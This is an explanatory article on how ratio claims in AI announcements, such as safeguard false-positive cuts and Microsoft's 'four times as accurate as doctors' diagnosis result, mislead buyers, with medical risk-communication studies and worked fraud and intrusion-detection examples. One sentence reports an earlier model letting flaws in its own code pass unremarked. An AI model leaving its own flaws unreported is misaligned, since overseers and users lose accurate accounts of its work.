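# How performance multipliers in AI announcements mislead deployment decisions

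## What a performance multiplier says and what it leaves out

A *performance multiplier* is a result stated as a ratio between two measurements, such as half the errors of the previous version or three times as many software flaws found as a rival product. Companies that build AI systems often use multipliers when they announce a new model. Many of the people who have to act on these figures run hospital departments, security teams or software companies, and are not statisticians. Their deployment decision is whether to adopt the system, for which cases, and with how much human checking of its output. A multiplier can be correct and still be of little use for that decision.

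*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of an AI model it released in September 2026, gives an example. The model has safeguards, which are filters that block requests that look like attempts at hacking. When they block a harmless request, that is a false positive. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote, the newest safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". That is a multiplier of 0.4, meaning four harmless requests are now blocked for every ten blocked before.

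Suppose a software company whose programmers complain about interruptions is considering the model. Its manager would first want to know how often the old safeguards stepped in. If they interrupted 50 of every 1,000 sessions, a 60% cut would prevent 30 interruptions per 1,000 sessions. If they interrupted 5, it would prevent three, and probably nobody would notice. Anthropic gives no starting rate. Later in the announcement, it makes a more exact and slightly different claim: users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These include interventions that stop real misuse. Part of the drop also comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search software for vulnerabilities. A team that does this kind of searching could gain a lot, while one whose programmers trigger the safeguards for other reasons could gain very little.

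### The baseline

The value from which an improvement starts is the *baseline*. Call it p, and call the multiplier m. The new value is p × m, so the gain is

p × m − p = p(m − 1)

This gain, the change in the rate itself, is the *absolute difference*. The *relative improvement* is that change divided by the starting rate, or m − 1, where m is the multiplier. Going from 1% to 2% is an absolute difference of one percentage point, or 10 more per 1,000, and a relative improvement of 100%.

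"Three times the success rate" therefore fits a system that went from 1% to 3%, where p(m − 1) is two points. It fits a system that went from 30% to 90% equally well, and there the gain is 60 points. (It is also a 200% improvement, not a 300% one. Writers mix up "three times as many" and "three times more" so often that it is safer to find the two rates and ignore the wording.)

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool...* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022), a paper on teaching people to read risk figures, compares a treatment that lowers a risk from 10% to 5% with one that lowers it from 2% to 1%. Both halve the risk, but the first spares five people in 100 and the second spares one. The paper also describes a 1995 British warning that a new generation of contraceptive pills raised the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%.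 The risk rose from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Relative figures also persuade people, including doctors, more than absolute ones do.

Multipliers below one work the same way. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass unremarked. That is about a quarter of the old rate, so m is about 0.25. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. For every 1,000 flaws, the first drop would mean 300 fewer pass unremarked, and the second would mean 30 fewer.

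When an announcement gives a multiplier for a success rate but omits the baseline, a reader can still work out the highest the baseline could have been. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the multiplier m can be at most 1/p, where p is the baseline. A system that starts at 40% can improve by a factor of at most 2.5. If a success rate really rose ninetyfold, it must have started at about 1.1% or lower, so huge multipliers on success rates come from systems that used to fail nearly every time. The limit does not apply to counts, such as the number of flaws a tool finds, which have no fixed maximum.

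Near the top of the scale accuracy can hardly grow at all, and the impressive multiplier moves over to the errors. Here are four invented changes:

| Accuracy | Times as accurate | Relative improvement | Absolute difference | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 3 | 200% | 2 points | 990 to 970 |
| 30% to 90% | 3 | 200% | 60 points | 700 to 100 |
| 50% to 75% | 1.5 | 50% | 25 points | 500 to 250 |
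| 98% to 99% | 1.01 | 1% | 1 point | 20 to 10 |

The last row can be accurately described as 1.01 times the accuracy, one percentage point more accuracy, or half the errors. A company that wants a striking headline will pick the third, and that choice may be legitimate. The blogger stephantul argues in *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* that error is the better thing to compare, because a model that is wrong 20% of the time is twice as bad as one that is wrong 10% of the time, and "10% worse" badly understates the gap.

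Whether that argument helps a buyer depends on how the buyer handles errors. Suppose an office processes 1,000 documents a month and pays a fixed sum to repair each mistake after a customer complains. If mistakes fall from 20 to 10, its repair bill halves, so "half the errors" describes the benefit accurately. A second office with the same workload can't let any mistake reach a customer, so a clerk reads all 1,000 documents to find the bad ones. After the same upgrade, the clerk still has to read every document, so the checking work stays almost the same.

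### The comparator

The *comparator* is the person, tool or earlier model that the AI system is measured against. The baseline is the comparator's score. The two are easy to confuse, and changing either one changes the multiplier.

The Fable 5.1 announcement illustrates this with its results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) made up of scientific research tasks that a model carries out with software tools. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 24.7%. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported this as "more than double", and the ratio is 2.1. The ratio is 1.8 against Opus 5, another Anthropic model, which scored 29.0%, and 2.3 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 22.4%. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 21.4%, a difference Anthropic attributes to noise, and using that score would make the ratio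 2.5. The same Fable 5.1 score therefore gives a multiplier anywhere from 1.8 to 2.5, depending on the comparison. The ratio that matters to a buyer is the one against whatever they use today.

Sometimes the model used for comparison is out of date. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan re-examined the launch of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose scores looked clearly better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's original release post of March 2023. By the time Opus launched, OpenAI offered newer versions, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Chan, who evaluates AI models professionally, does not think this was deceit, because outsiders struggle to keep up with a rival's quiet updates. He also thought Opus was slightly better in use.

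### When the target is rare

Many AI systems search for something, such as a tumour, a fraud or an attack on a computer network. A single multiplier cannot fully describe their performance, because they can both miss real cases and raise false alarms.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a system detects. If there are 100 real attacks and it raises an alarm for 99, its sensitivity is 99%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, so that 10 alarms over 1,000 harmless events make a rate of 1%. The *base rate* is how common the target is among all the cases examined, for example 100 attacks in 1,000,000 events, or 0.01%. What the person who answers the alarms cares about is *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. It follows from the other three. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

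precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all events that are real and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also set one off.

If 100 of 1,000,000 events are real threats, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999. The staff receive 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are correct, so precision is just under 1%.

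Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates the formula with a medical example that uses the same three rates. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and the test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. The patient's chance of having the disease is about 1%, though most people guess far higher.

The detector itself has nothing wrong with it. Move it to a place where threats are common and nearly every alarm is right:

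| Real threats per 1,000,000 events | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (40%) | 396,000 | 6,000 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The top row is less artificial than it looks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) cites a network test dataset in which 40% of the samples were attacks, a much higher share than on any working network.

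The formula also shows which improvements matter. If the detector's maker announces that it now misses no threats, the bottom row gains only one correct alarm on top of the 99. If the detector instead produces a tenth as many false positives, the staff get about 1,000 false alarms rather than 9,999, and precision rises to 9%. That saves them a great deal of work, though about ten alarms in eleven are still false.

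A buyer also has to check how a metric is defined. Erbacher collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from research papers on intrusion detection and found several that contradict each other. Some researchers divide the false alarms by all harmless events, which gives the false-positive rate. Others divide them by all alarms. For the detector above, the first method gives 1% and the second gives 99%. If a vendor accurately quotes the first figure to a customer who assumes the second definition, the customer will expect 1% of alarms to be false when 99% are.

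Accuracy is no better a guide here. The detector classifies 990,000 of the million events correctly, so it is 99% accurate, but a device that never raises an alarm would be 99.99% accurate because it would classify 999,900 correctly. Erbacher concludes that accuracy is useless for this kind of work because it counts ignoring a harmless event as a success equal to catching an attack.

### Four ways a correct multiplier misleads

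Chan thinks specific claims about benchmark scores in AI press releases are almost always correct. Buyers go wrong in what they infer from them. For example, a hypothetical insurer receives 12,000 claims a month, of which 60 are fraudulent. A vendor offers it an AI system that "catches four times as much fraud".

A multiplier first leaves out the baseline. A fourfold improvement could mean that the system detects 20% of frauds instead of 5%, which for this insurer is 12 a month instead of 3. It could also mean 80% instead of 20%, or 48 a month instead of 12. When the insurer asks, the vendor confirms the better case, a rise from 20% to 80%, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

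The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, meaning how common fraud is among the claims. The vendor tested the system on 1,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent. It flagged 160 of the frauds and 40 honest claims, so 80% of its flags were right. At the insurer, one claim in 200 is fraudulent. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the system would flag 48 frauds and 597 honest claims out of 12,000, and about 7% of its flags would be right.

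A third problem arises when the multiplier compares the system with something nobody would use in practice. The vendor's 20% comes from an old filter that applies a few fixed rules. The insurer gave up such filters years ago and employs investigators, who catch 42 of the 60 frauds. The system catches 48, or 1.14 times as many.

Finally, the test may have a different *case mix* from the work, meaning different kinds of cases or different proportions of them. Two-thirds of the frauds in the vendor's test were motor claims and one-third were property claims. The system caught 90% of the motor frauds and 60% of the property frauds, or 80% overall. The insurer has the opposite mix, with 20 motor frauds and 40 property frauds a month. The system would catch 18 of the motor frauds and 24 of the property frauds. That total of 42 is the number the investigators already catch, so the multiplier is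 now 1.

A test can differ from the work in its *harness* as well as its case mix. The harness is the software that gives a model tools and tasks and checks its output. The same model might catch 80% of frauds in a harness that looks up each customer's earlier claims, but 60% on a computer system that cannot supply them. The prompt can also change a score. Chan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a well-known knowledge test when it reasoned step by step and 87.2% when it did not, and that OpenAI's announcement compared the higher score with those of rivals that had not reasoned this way.

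*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. The ten include weak comparisons, neglected base rates and tests confined to the laboratory, which correspond closely to gaps in the insurer's story. More than half of the papers were at least partly limited to laboratory tests, and 10% contained clear cases of the base-rate fallacy. There is no obvious reason to expect more care from a product announcement than from these peer-reviewed papers.

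The insurer can avoid most of these problems by running a trial on its own claims, which is also Chan's main advice to people choosing between models. A trial gives a *field result*, which is measured where the system is used, with its real users and ordinary cases. If the system finds 42 of 60 frauds in a month's trial, the field result is 70%, ten points below the vendor's test result.

The system may still be useful even though it catches 42 frauds, the same number as the investigators. The investigators catch 70% of both kinds of fraud, so they find 14 of the 20 motor frauds, while the system finds 18. If the insurer gave the system the motor claims and left the property claims with the investigators, it would catch 46 in total. If motor claims also make up a third of the honest claims, the system will wrongly flag about 199 of them a month, and someone has to check each one before the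 insurer sends the customer an accusing letter. The insurer would catch four more frauds a month and save the hours its investigators spend reading motor claims, but it would have about 217 flagged claims to check. It could check them all, or only those above a certain sum. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what a fraud costs and how long a check takes, and the insurer can find out both without the vendor's help.

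## How relative figures change people's decisions

A buyer who sees only a ratio may decide differently from one who sees the two rates behind it. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have described the same treatment in several ways and counted how many people wanted it.

### One drug, six descriptions

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, ran an online randomised trial with 2,978 adults, mostly from the United States, Norway and Canada. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower cholesterol and with it the risk of heart disease. They would have to take a pill every day and pay $50 a month. Before seeing any figures on the drug's effect, each person rated from 0 to 100 how difficult it would be to get heart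 disease, to pay the $50 and to take the daily pill.

The website then showed each participant one of six descriptions, chosen at random. All six described the same effect, a 30% cut in the ten-year risk of heart disease, from 6% without statins to 4.2% with them. The middle column below shows how to calculate each figure from those two rates.

| Format | The effect in that format | Chose the drug |
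|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 30% lower risk | 74.0% |
| Absolute difference | 1.8 percentage points lower risk | 50.7% |
| Number needed to treat | 56 people take statins for ten years to spare one of them | 55.2% |
| Rates with and without the drug | 4.2% instead of 6% | 52.9% |
| Tablets needed to take | about 200,000 tablets to spare one person | 55.5% |
| Natural frequencies (counts of people) | 42 in 1,000 instead of 60 in 1,000 | 51.9% |

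Among people who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% for the other five formats.

The relative figure raised the share of people choosing the drug by about 20 points, however much they minded heart disease compared with the bother of preventing it. Carling and colleagues scored this preference by subtracting each person's ratings for the cost and the daily pill from their rating for heart disease. In all six groups, people with higher scores chose the drug more often, as they would if they were deciding sensibly. At the lower quartile of scores, the researchers' model predicts that 66% would take the drug after seeing the relative figure and 46% after seeing an absolute one. At the upper quartile, the shares are 84% and 63%. So people who cared fairly little about heart disease and saw "30%" were slightly more likely to accept the drug than people who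 cared a lot and saw an absolute figure.

A cut of 1.8 points may well be worth $50 a month to some people, so 74% is not necessarily the wrong answer. But roughly one person in five would have answered differently if the same facts had been worded differently. About 78% of those who saw the relative figure said they understood the information well, much the same as in most of the other groups, and confidence in the decision did not differ significantly between formats.

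The sample was not typical of the public. People found the trial through websites, emails and friends, 63% had at least 17 years of education, and for 68% the scenario had little or no relevance to their own health. No one actually paid for or took the medication. The researchers had planned for 750 to 800 people per group but stopped recruiting after two years with about 500, before looking at the results. The smaller sample hardly affects the main finding, since chance does not produce a gap of about 20 points in groups this size. But the trial found no difference in how well the absolute formats helped people follow their own values, and it may have been too small to find one. The people who choose software for hospitals and security teams are probably closer in education to these participants than to the general public.

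### Doctors and patients

Medical training gives little protection against being swayed by relative figures. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, questioned 145 Swedish family doctors at five lectures, and the doctors answered on keypads as if they were the patient. Imagining themselves as a 55-year-old woman, 68% of those who answered said they would take a drug that cut their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease over ten years by 50%. Shortly afterwards they considered the same drug, described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, and 18% said yes. In another example, about a 60-year-old man at higher risk, 86% accepted a drug that cut their risk by a third and 16% accepted one that raised their chance of staying well from 97% to 98%.

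The ratio alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 50 points or more. The same audiences answered both versions, always in the same order, and the wording also changed from the risk of dying to the chance of staying well. The doctors may not have contradicted themselves, because the first question gave "by 50%" without a baseline and they learned only from the later one that the risk started at 2%. Many of them seem to have assumed it was higher. Readers of a product announcement are in the same position when they see a claim of half the errors with no starting rate.

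*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review from Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covers 35 studies. On average, people perceived relative reductions as larger than absolute ones and found them more persuasive, by 0.66 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the relative figure found the treatment more convincing than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute one. The effect did not differ between health professionals and consumers. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality. None of the studies measured what people did, and none involved policy makers. The search for studies ended in October 2007, before the statin trial came out. The review and the trial share several researchers.

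Patients who have the condition react similarly. The review *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study of people with high blood pressure. Hardly any would have refused treatment when they read about its relative effect, but 23% would have refused when given the absolute risk reduction, 32% when given the number needed to treat, and 56% when given their personal probability of benefiting.

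### Does the size of the ratio matter?

If relative figures informed people's decisions, larger ones should persuade more people. *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* (Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 1,519 Danes aged 40 and over. Interviewers described a drug to prevent heart attacks that had mild side effects and cost about £45 a year. They told each participant that it cut the risk by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%, chosen at random. About half the participants also heard the baseline risk, that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years.

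| Relative reduction | Deaths avoided per 1,000 people | Accepted, baseline given | Accepted, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 53.8% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 4 | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 6 | 63.8% | 56.5% |

The last drug does six times as much good as the first for the same price, but acceptance is only 14 points higher in one column and 9 points higher in the other. Above a 10% reduction, neither column shows a significant trend. Three-quarters of the participants said the effect was not difficult to understand, and they were more likely than the rest to accept the drug.

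The baseline did not help either. Overall, 57% of people who heard it accepted the drug, compared with 58% of those who did not. Sorensen and colleagues point out that "10 in 1,000" may have sounded much like the "slightly increased risk" that everyone heard about, so this was a weak test of the baseline. Some people may also have misread 10% as ten percentage points. Still, a baseline printed beside a ratio leaves readers to multiply the two, and many evidently don't. To inform them, an announcement has to give the result as well. If buyers of AI react as these Danes did, "twice as accurate" and "four times as accurate" could impress them about equally, though this is a guess that a vendor could test cheaply.

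### Why the ratio is still worth having

Relative effects have the advantage of being, on average, more consistent than absolute ones between groups of patients (Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2013, *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*). Absolute effects almost have to vary, because the baseline risk varies. Suppose statins cut everyone's risk by 30%. They would then spare 6 people per 1,000 where the ten-year risk is 2%, 18 where it is 6% and 60 where it is 20%. A high-risk patient who reads only "1.8 percentage points", from a trial of people at 6%, will badly underestimate how much the drug would help them.

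The sensible way to use a study's ratio is to apply it to one's own baseline. A buyer of AI would multiply the vendor's ratio by their current error rate or detection rate, if the ratio holds in their setting.

That condition is demanding. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) reports the common belief that risk ratios are more stable across populations, along with recent doubts about the evidence for it. An AI system's relative gain can disappear entirely, as the fourfold gain in fraud detection did when the calculation included the hypothetical insurer's own investigators and claims. People can be confident in a drug's ratio when trials on different populations give similar values, but an announcement with a single benchmark result provides no comparable evidence.

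Relative figures cause the most trouble when a seller gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. Alonso-Coello and colleagues use the term "mismatched framing" for reports that do this. For example, a seller might say that a security tool "catches 40% more attacks while the false-positive rate rises by just one percentage point". On a network with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 events, where the old tool caught 50, the new one would catch 20 more attacks and raise about 10,000 more false alarms.

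Many people like relative figures, too. After making their choice, participants in the statin trial saw all six formats and picked a favourite. Natural frequencies (counts of people) were the favourite of 31%, and the relative reduction of 30%. Only 5% picked the bare absolute difference, so a company that replaced its multiplier with "1.8 points better" would be using a format that few people prefer. Natural frequencies look like the better replacement. They include the baseline, and 86% of the participants who had first seen the drug's effect as natural frequencies said they understood it well, the highest share of any group.

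### Experiments with AI accuracy figures

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people from an online panel used a simulated market for AI systems. Each person judged whether ten skin marks were cancerous, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were fake. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a small sum for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while bad ones, which the researchers call lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

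Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% for each system, but a third of the lemons (the low-quality systems) also had the high score. Products can similarly do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A smaller group of 30 people, who were shown nine lemons, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which identified every lemon.

People who saw accuracy scores used AI no more and no less often than people who saw none, but they picked better systems. With three lemons in the pool they got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was about 0.3 and may have been chance. The base rate explains why the scores helped less and less:

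| Lemons among the ten | Good systems among those with the high score | Expected share of correct answers from a high-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues expected an unaided person to be right about 55% of the time, so in the worst market, choosing a system with a 90% score was a worse choice than answering alone, though the score looked the same as in the other markets. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were lemons did not improve significantly. They used AI too little where lemons were rare and too much where lemons were common.

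Complete information did not solve the problem either. The 30 people who could identify the good system with certainty handed only 58% of their decisions to it, although it was right 90% of the time. As a result, they each missed about five correct answers. Even with better reporting, people can therefore turn down useful help, which is the opposite of the error in the statin trial.

A warning about a system's weaknesses may affect people's trust more than general information does. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer. They varied the introduction, from no examples to examples of confident and unconfident predictions. One group also learned that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the system's output. Only this disclosure reliably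 affected how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of single cases. The match did not steadily improve over the 15 cases.

None of these experiments showed an AI multiplier to a manager, doctor or official who had to decide on a purchase. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) recruited people likely to make AI adoption decisions, but it varied arguments about fairness, not performance figures. Applying the drug-choice results to AI purchases is therefore an inference. It is more plausible because relative figures sway doctors as much as lay people, even in the doctors' own field.

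Relative figures may influence a company less than a person filling in a web form, because a company usually takes longer to decide, involves several people and so has more information to consider. In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), hiring managers agreed with an AI system's recommendations about equally often however the experimenters framed them, possibly because the managers also had other information about the candidates. But the framing may have been too weak, and it concerned single recommendations, not the system's overall performance. Researchers could test the effect directly by telling half of a group of hospital managers that a diagnostic system makes half as many errors as the old one, telling the other half that it raises accuracy from 98% to 99%, and counting how many in each half want to buy it.

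## Microsoft's claim that its AI diagnoses four times as accurately as doctors

King and Nori (2025), both Microsoft employees, announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the company's AI system could correctly diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult hospital cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". Microsoft published the post on its website on 30 June 2025. The system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes a language model ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis, much as a doctor would. It was a research project that hospitals could not buy, so the figure could only affect their expectations of medical AI in general. The multiplier is correct, but it comes from an unusual set of patients and from doctors working under unusual rules.

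### How the test worked

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard and doctors can learn from them. The patients' illnesses ranged from common ones such as Covid-19 pneumonia to very rare ones, such as a tumour that caused a newborn's blood sugar to fall.

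The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, too little oxygen in his blood and cloudy patches on his lung images. The doctor or AI can then ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, which Nori and colleagues call the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It won't fill an order for "blood work", but it will give the result of a named blood test. When someone orders a test that the journal never mentioned, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the file. An early version answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the question wasn't leading toward the diagnosis. Doctors checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible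 problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

The invented results are probably cleaner than real ones, because the Gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it writes them. In one transcript in the paper, MAI-DxO orders a biopsy to confirm a rare disease, and the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits, whereas a real biopsy can be inconclusive. But the human doctors got their results from the same Gatekeeper, so this should distort the scores more than the ratio between them.

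A third model, the Judge, compares the diagnosis with the one in the journal and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from human doctors, and disagreed with the Judge about five. In four of the five, the Judge had marked as incorrect an answer the physicians considered correct.

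Each case also has a total cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and tests are priced at what a large US health system charged in 2023. Running the AI adds about 15 cents a case.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three likeliest diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks the others' work. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the five roles, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. The panel then confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

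### The doctors in the comparison

Microsoft compared its AI with 21 doctors from the US and the UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the Gatekeeper through a chat window and were given cases only from the 56 most recent. On average, each doctor attempted 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each, or about seven hours in total. The doctors got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%.

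Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues imposed the ban partly because the journal's cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and because some search engines show AI summaries that might contain hints. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than a chatbot's. King and Nori describe the ban as a way to get "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

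These are sound reasons for an experiment, but a family doctor with a baffling patient looks things up, asks a colleague or sends the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that in a complex cancer case the family doctor's job is to form a first idea and refer the patient to an oncologist, and they ask whether such an AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

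In *AI vs doctors*, the clinicians and researchers Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy also objected to the ban, and added that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human doctors. I would put less weight on the number. The group produced 764 diagnoses, and even its best member scored less than half as high as the AI, so 200 generalists under the same rules would probably have done about as badly. It matters more that the group had no specialists and nobody with a textbook.

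### The multiplier against other comparators

The best setting of MAI-DxO, with o3 as the underlying model, got 85.5% of the cases right. Dividing that by the score of each possible comparator gives very different multipliers:

| Comparator | Accuracy | Multiplier for MAI-DxO | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average doctor, no references | 19.9% | 4.3 | 65.6 points |
| Best of the 21 doctors | 41% | 2.1 | 44.5 points |
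| GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alone | 49.3% | 1.7 | 36.2 points |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 1.09 | 6.9 points |

The second row is a little unfair to the AI, because the best score among 21 doctors is partly luck. The last row matters most to anyone thinking of buying an orchestrator. With a few lines of instructions, o3 was already 3.9 times as accurate as the doctors, so almost all of the headline multiplier comes from OpenAI's model. Microsoft's software raised it from 3.9 to 4.3.

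MAI-DxO helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models that Nori and colleagues tested. In its ordinary setting, it raised o3's accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 85.5% result came from an *ensemble*, in which several simulated panels work on the same case separately and another panel picks the best answer. The ensemble's improvement over o3 alone was statistically significant, and its error rate was about a third lower, at 14.5% against 21.4%.

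The headline ratio also compares scores on different sets of cases. The AI's 85.5% covers all 304 cases, while the doctors' 19.9% covers only the latest 56. King and Nori obscure this difference by writing that the doctors scored 20% "on the same tasks". Correcting it hardly changes the result and may even help the AI, which tended to do somewhat better on the 56 than on the full set. In an appendix, Nori and colleagues report that MAI-DxO with o3 solved 83.9% of those 56 cases, which gives a like-for-like multiplier of 4.2. Most of the 56 were also published after the companies had finished collecting training data for their models, so the AI is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

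### Accuracy and savings come from different settings

Microsoft also announced that the AI was cheaper than doctors, which is true of one of its settings. The table adds the cost per correct diagnosis, which is the average cost of a case divided by the share of cases solved.

| | Accuracy | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
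| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | about $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |

The setting that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors, while the one that cost about 19% less than the doctors scored 79.9%. A reader who sees "85%" and "lower costs" in the same announcement is likely to assume that one setting achieved both.

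The AI's cost per correct diagnosis is much lower than the doctors' in every setting. The doctors spent less per case than the ensemble did, but their diagnosis was wrong four out of five times. If anything, the table understates the AI's advantage, because the doctors usually ordered one test at a time and could stop when they had seen enough, while the AI ordered in batches. When Nori and colleagues made MAI-DxO order tests one at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

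The average cost per correct diagnosis can hide a high cost for each additional one, though. Over 1,000 such cases, moving from the budget setting to the ensemble would add 56 correct diagnoses and about $4.8 million in tests, or about $85,500 per extra correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying for a patient with a treatable cancer, but a hospital would want to know the figure before choosing the setting with the best headline result.

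### What the test could not measure

Every patient in the test had a disease that someone eventually diagnosed. Nori and colleagues state that they could not measure a false-positive rate because the test included no healthy patients and none with harmless conditions. A system that never concluded that a patient was healthy would therefore have lost no marks.

Suppose a general clinic sees 2,000 patients with vague complaints such as tiredness, and 20 of them have a serious hidden disease. If the AI finds 85% of these, as it did in the test, it catches 17. The other 1,980 have nothing serious, and the number who get a false alarm depends on the AI's false alarm rate, which the test did not measure. The last column assumes that each false alarm leads to tests costing $2,396, the average for the budget setting.

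| Well patients who get a serious diagnosis | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Cost of testing the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 46% | $48,000 |
| 5% | 99 | 15% | $237,000 |
| 20% | 396 | 4% | $949,000 |

All three rows are consistent with 85.5% accuracy on the journal's cases. As with the attack detector earlier, precision falls sharply when the target is rare. In a clinic, false alarms also lead to biopsies and frightened people, on top of the bill. Doctors raise false alarms too, but the test did not measure theirs, so the AI could be better or worse than the doctors on this point.

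Microsoft disclosed these limits. Nori and colleagues write that they do not know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions, and King and Nori say in their post that the system needs more testing on common illnesses. Nori and colleagues also argue that the results point to possible gains for doctors in remote and poorly resourced places. This is a fair point, because a doctor with no specialist to call works in conditions closer to those of the 21 doctors in the study.

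The resemblance is only partial, because a remote clinic still sees mostly ordinary patients and may be unable to do the scans and biopsies that the AI orders. The AI would fit better if the doctor referred only the patients they could not diagnose. Suppose the doctor in the example refers 50 such patients, 15 of them seriously ill. With the same 85% success rate on ill patients and a 5% false-positive rate, the AI would correctly diagnose about 13 of the 15 and raise about two false alarms. Five ill patients would never reach it, and both rates might be worse among puzzling patients. Even so, a remote clinic could learn a lot from a trial of this arrangement.

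### The claim in the paper, the post and the press

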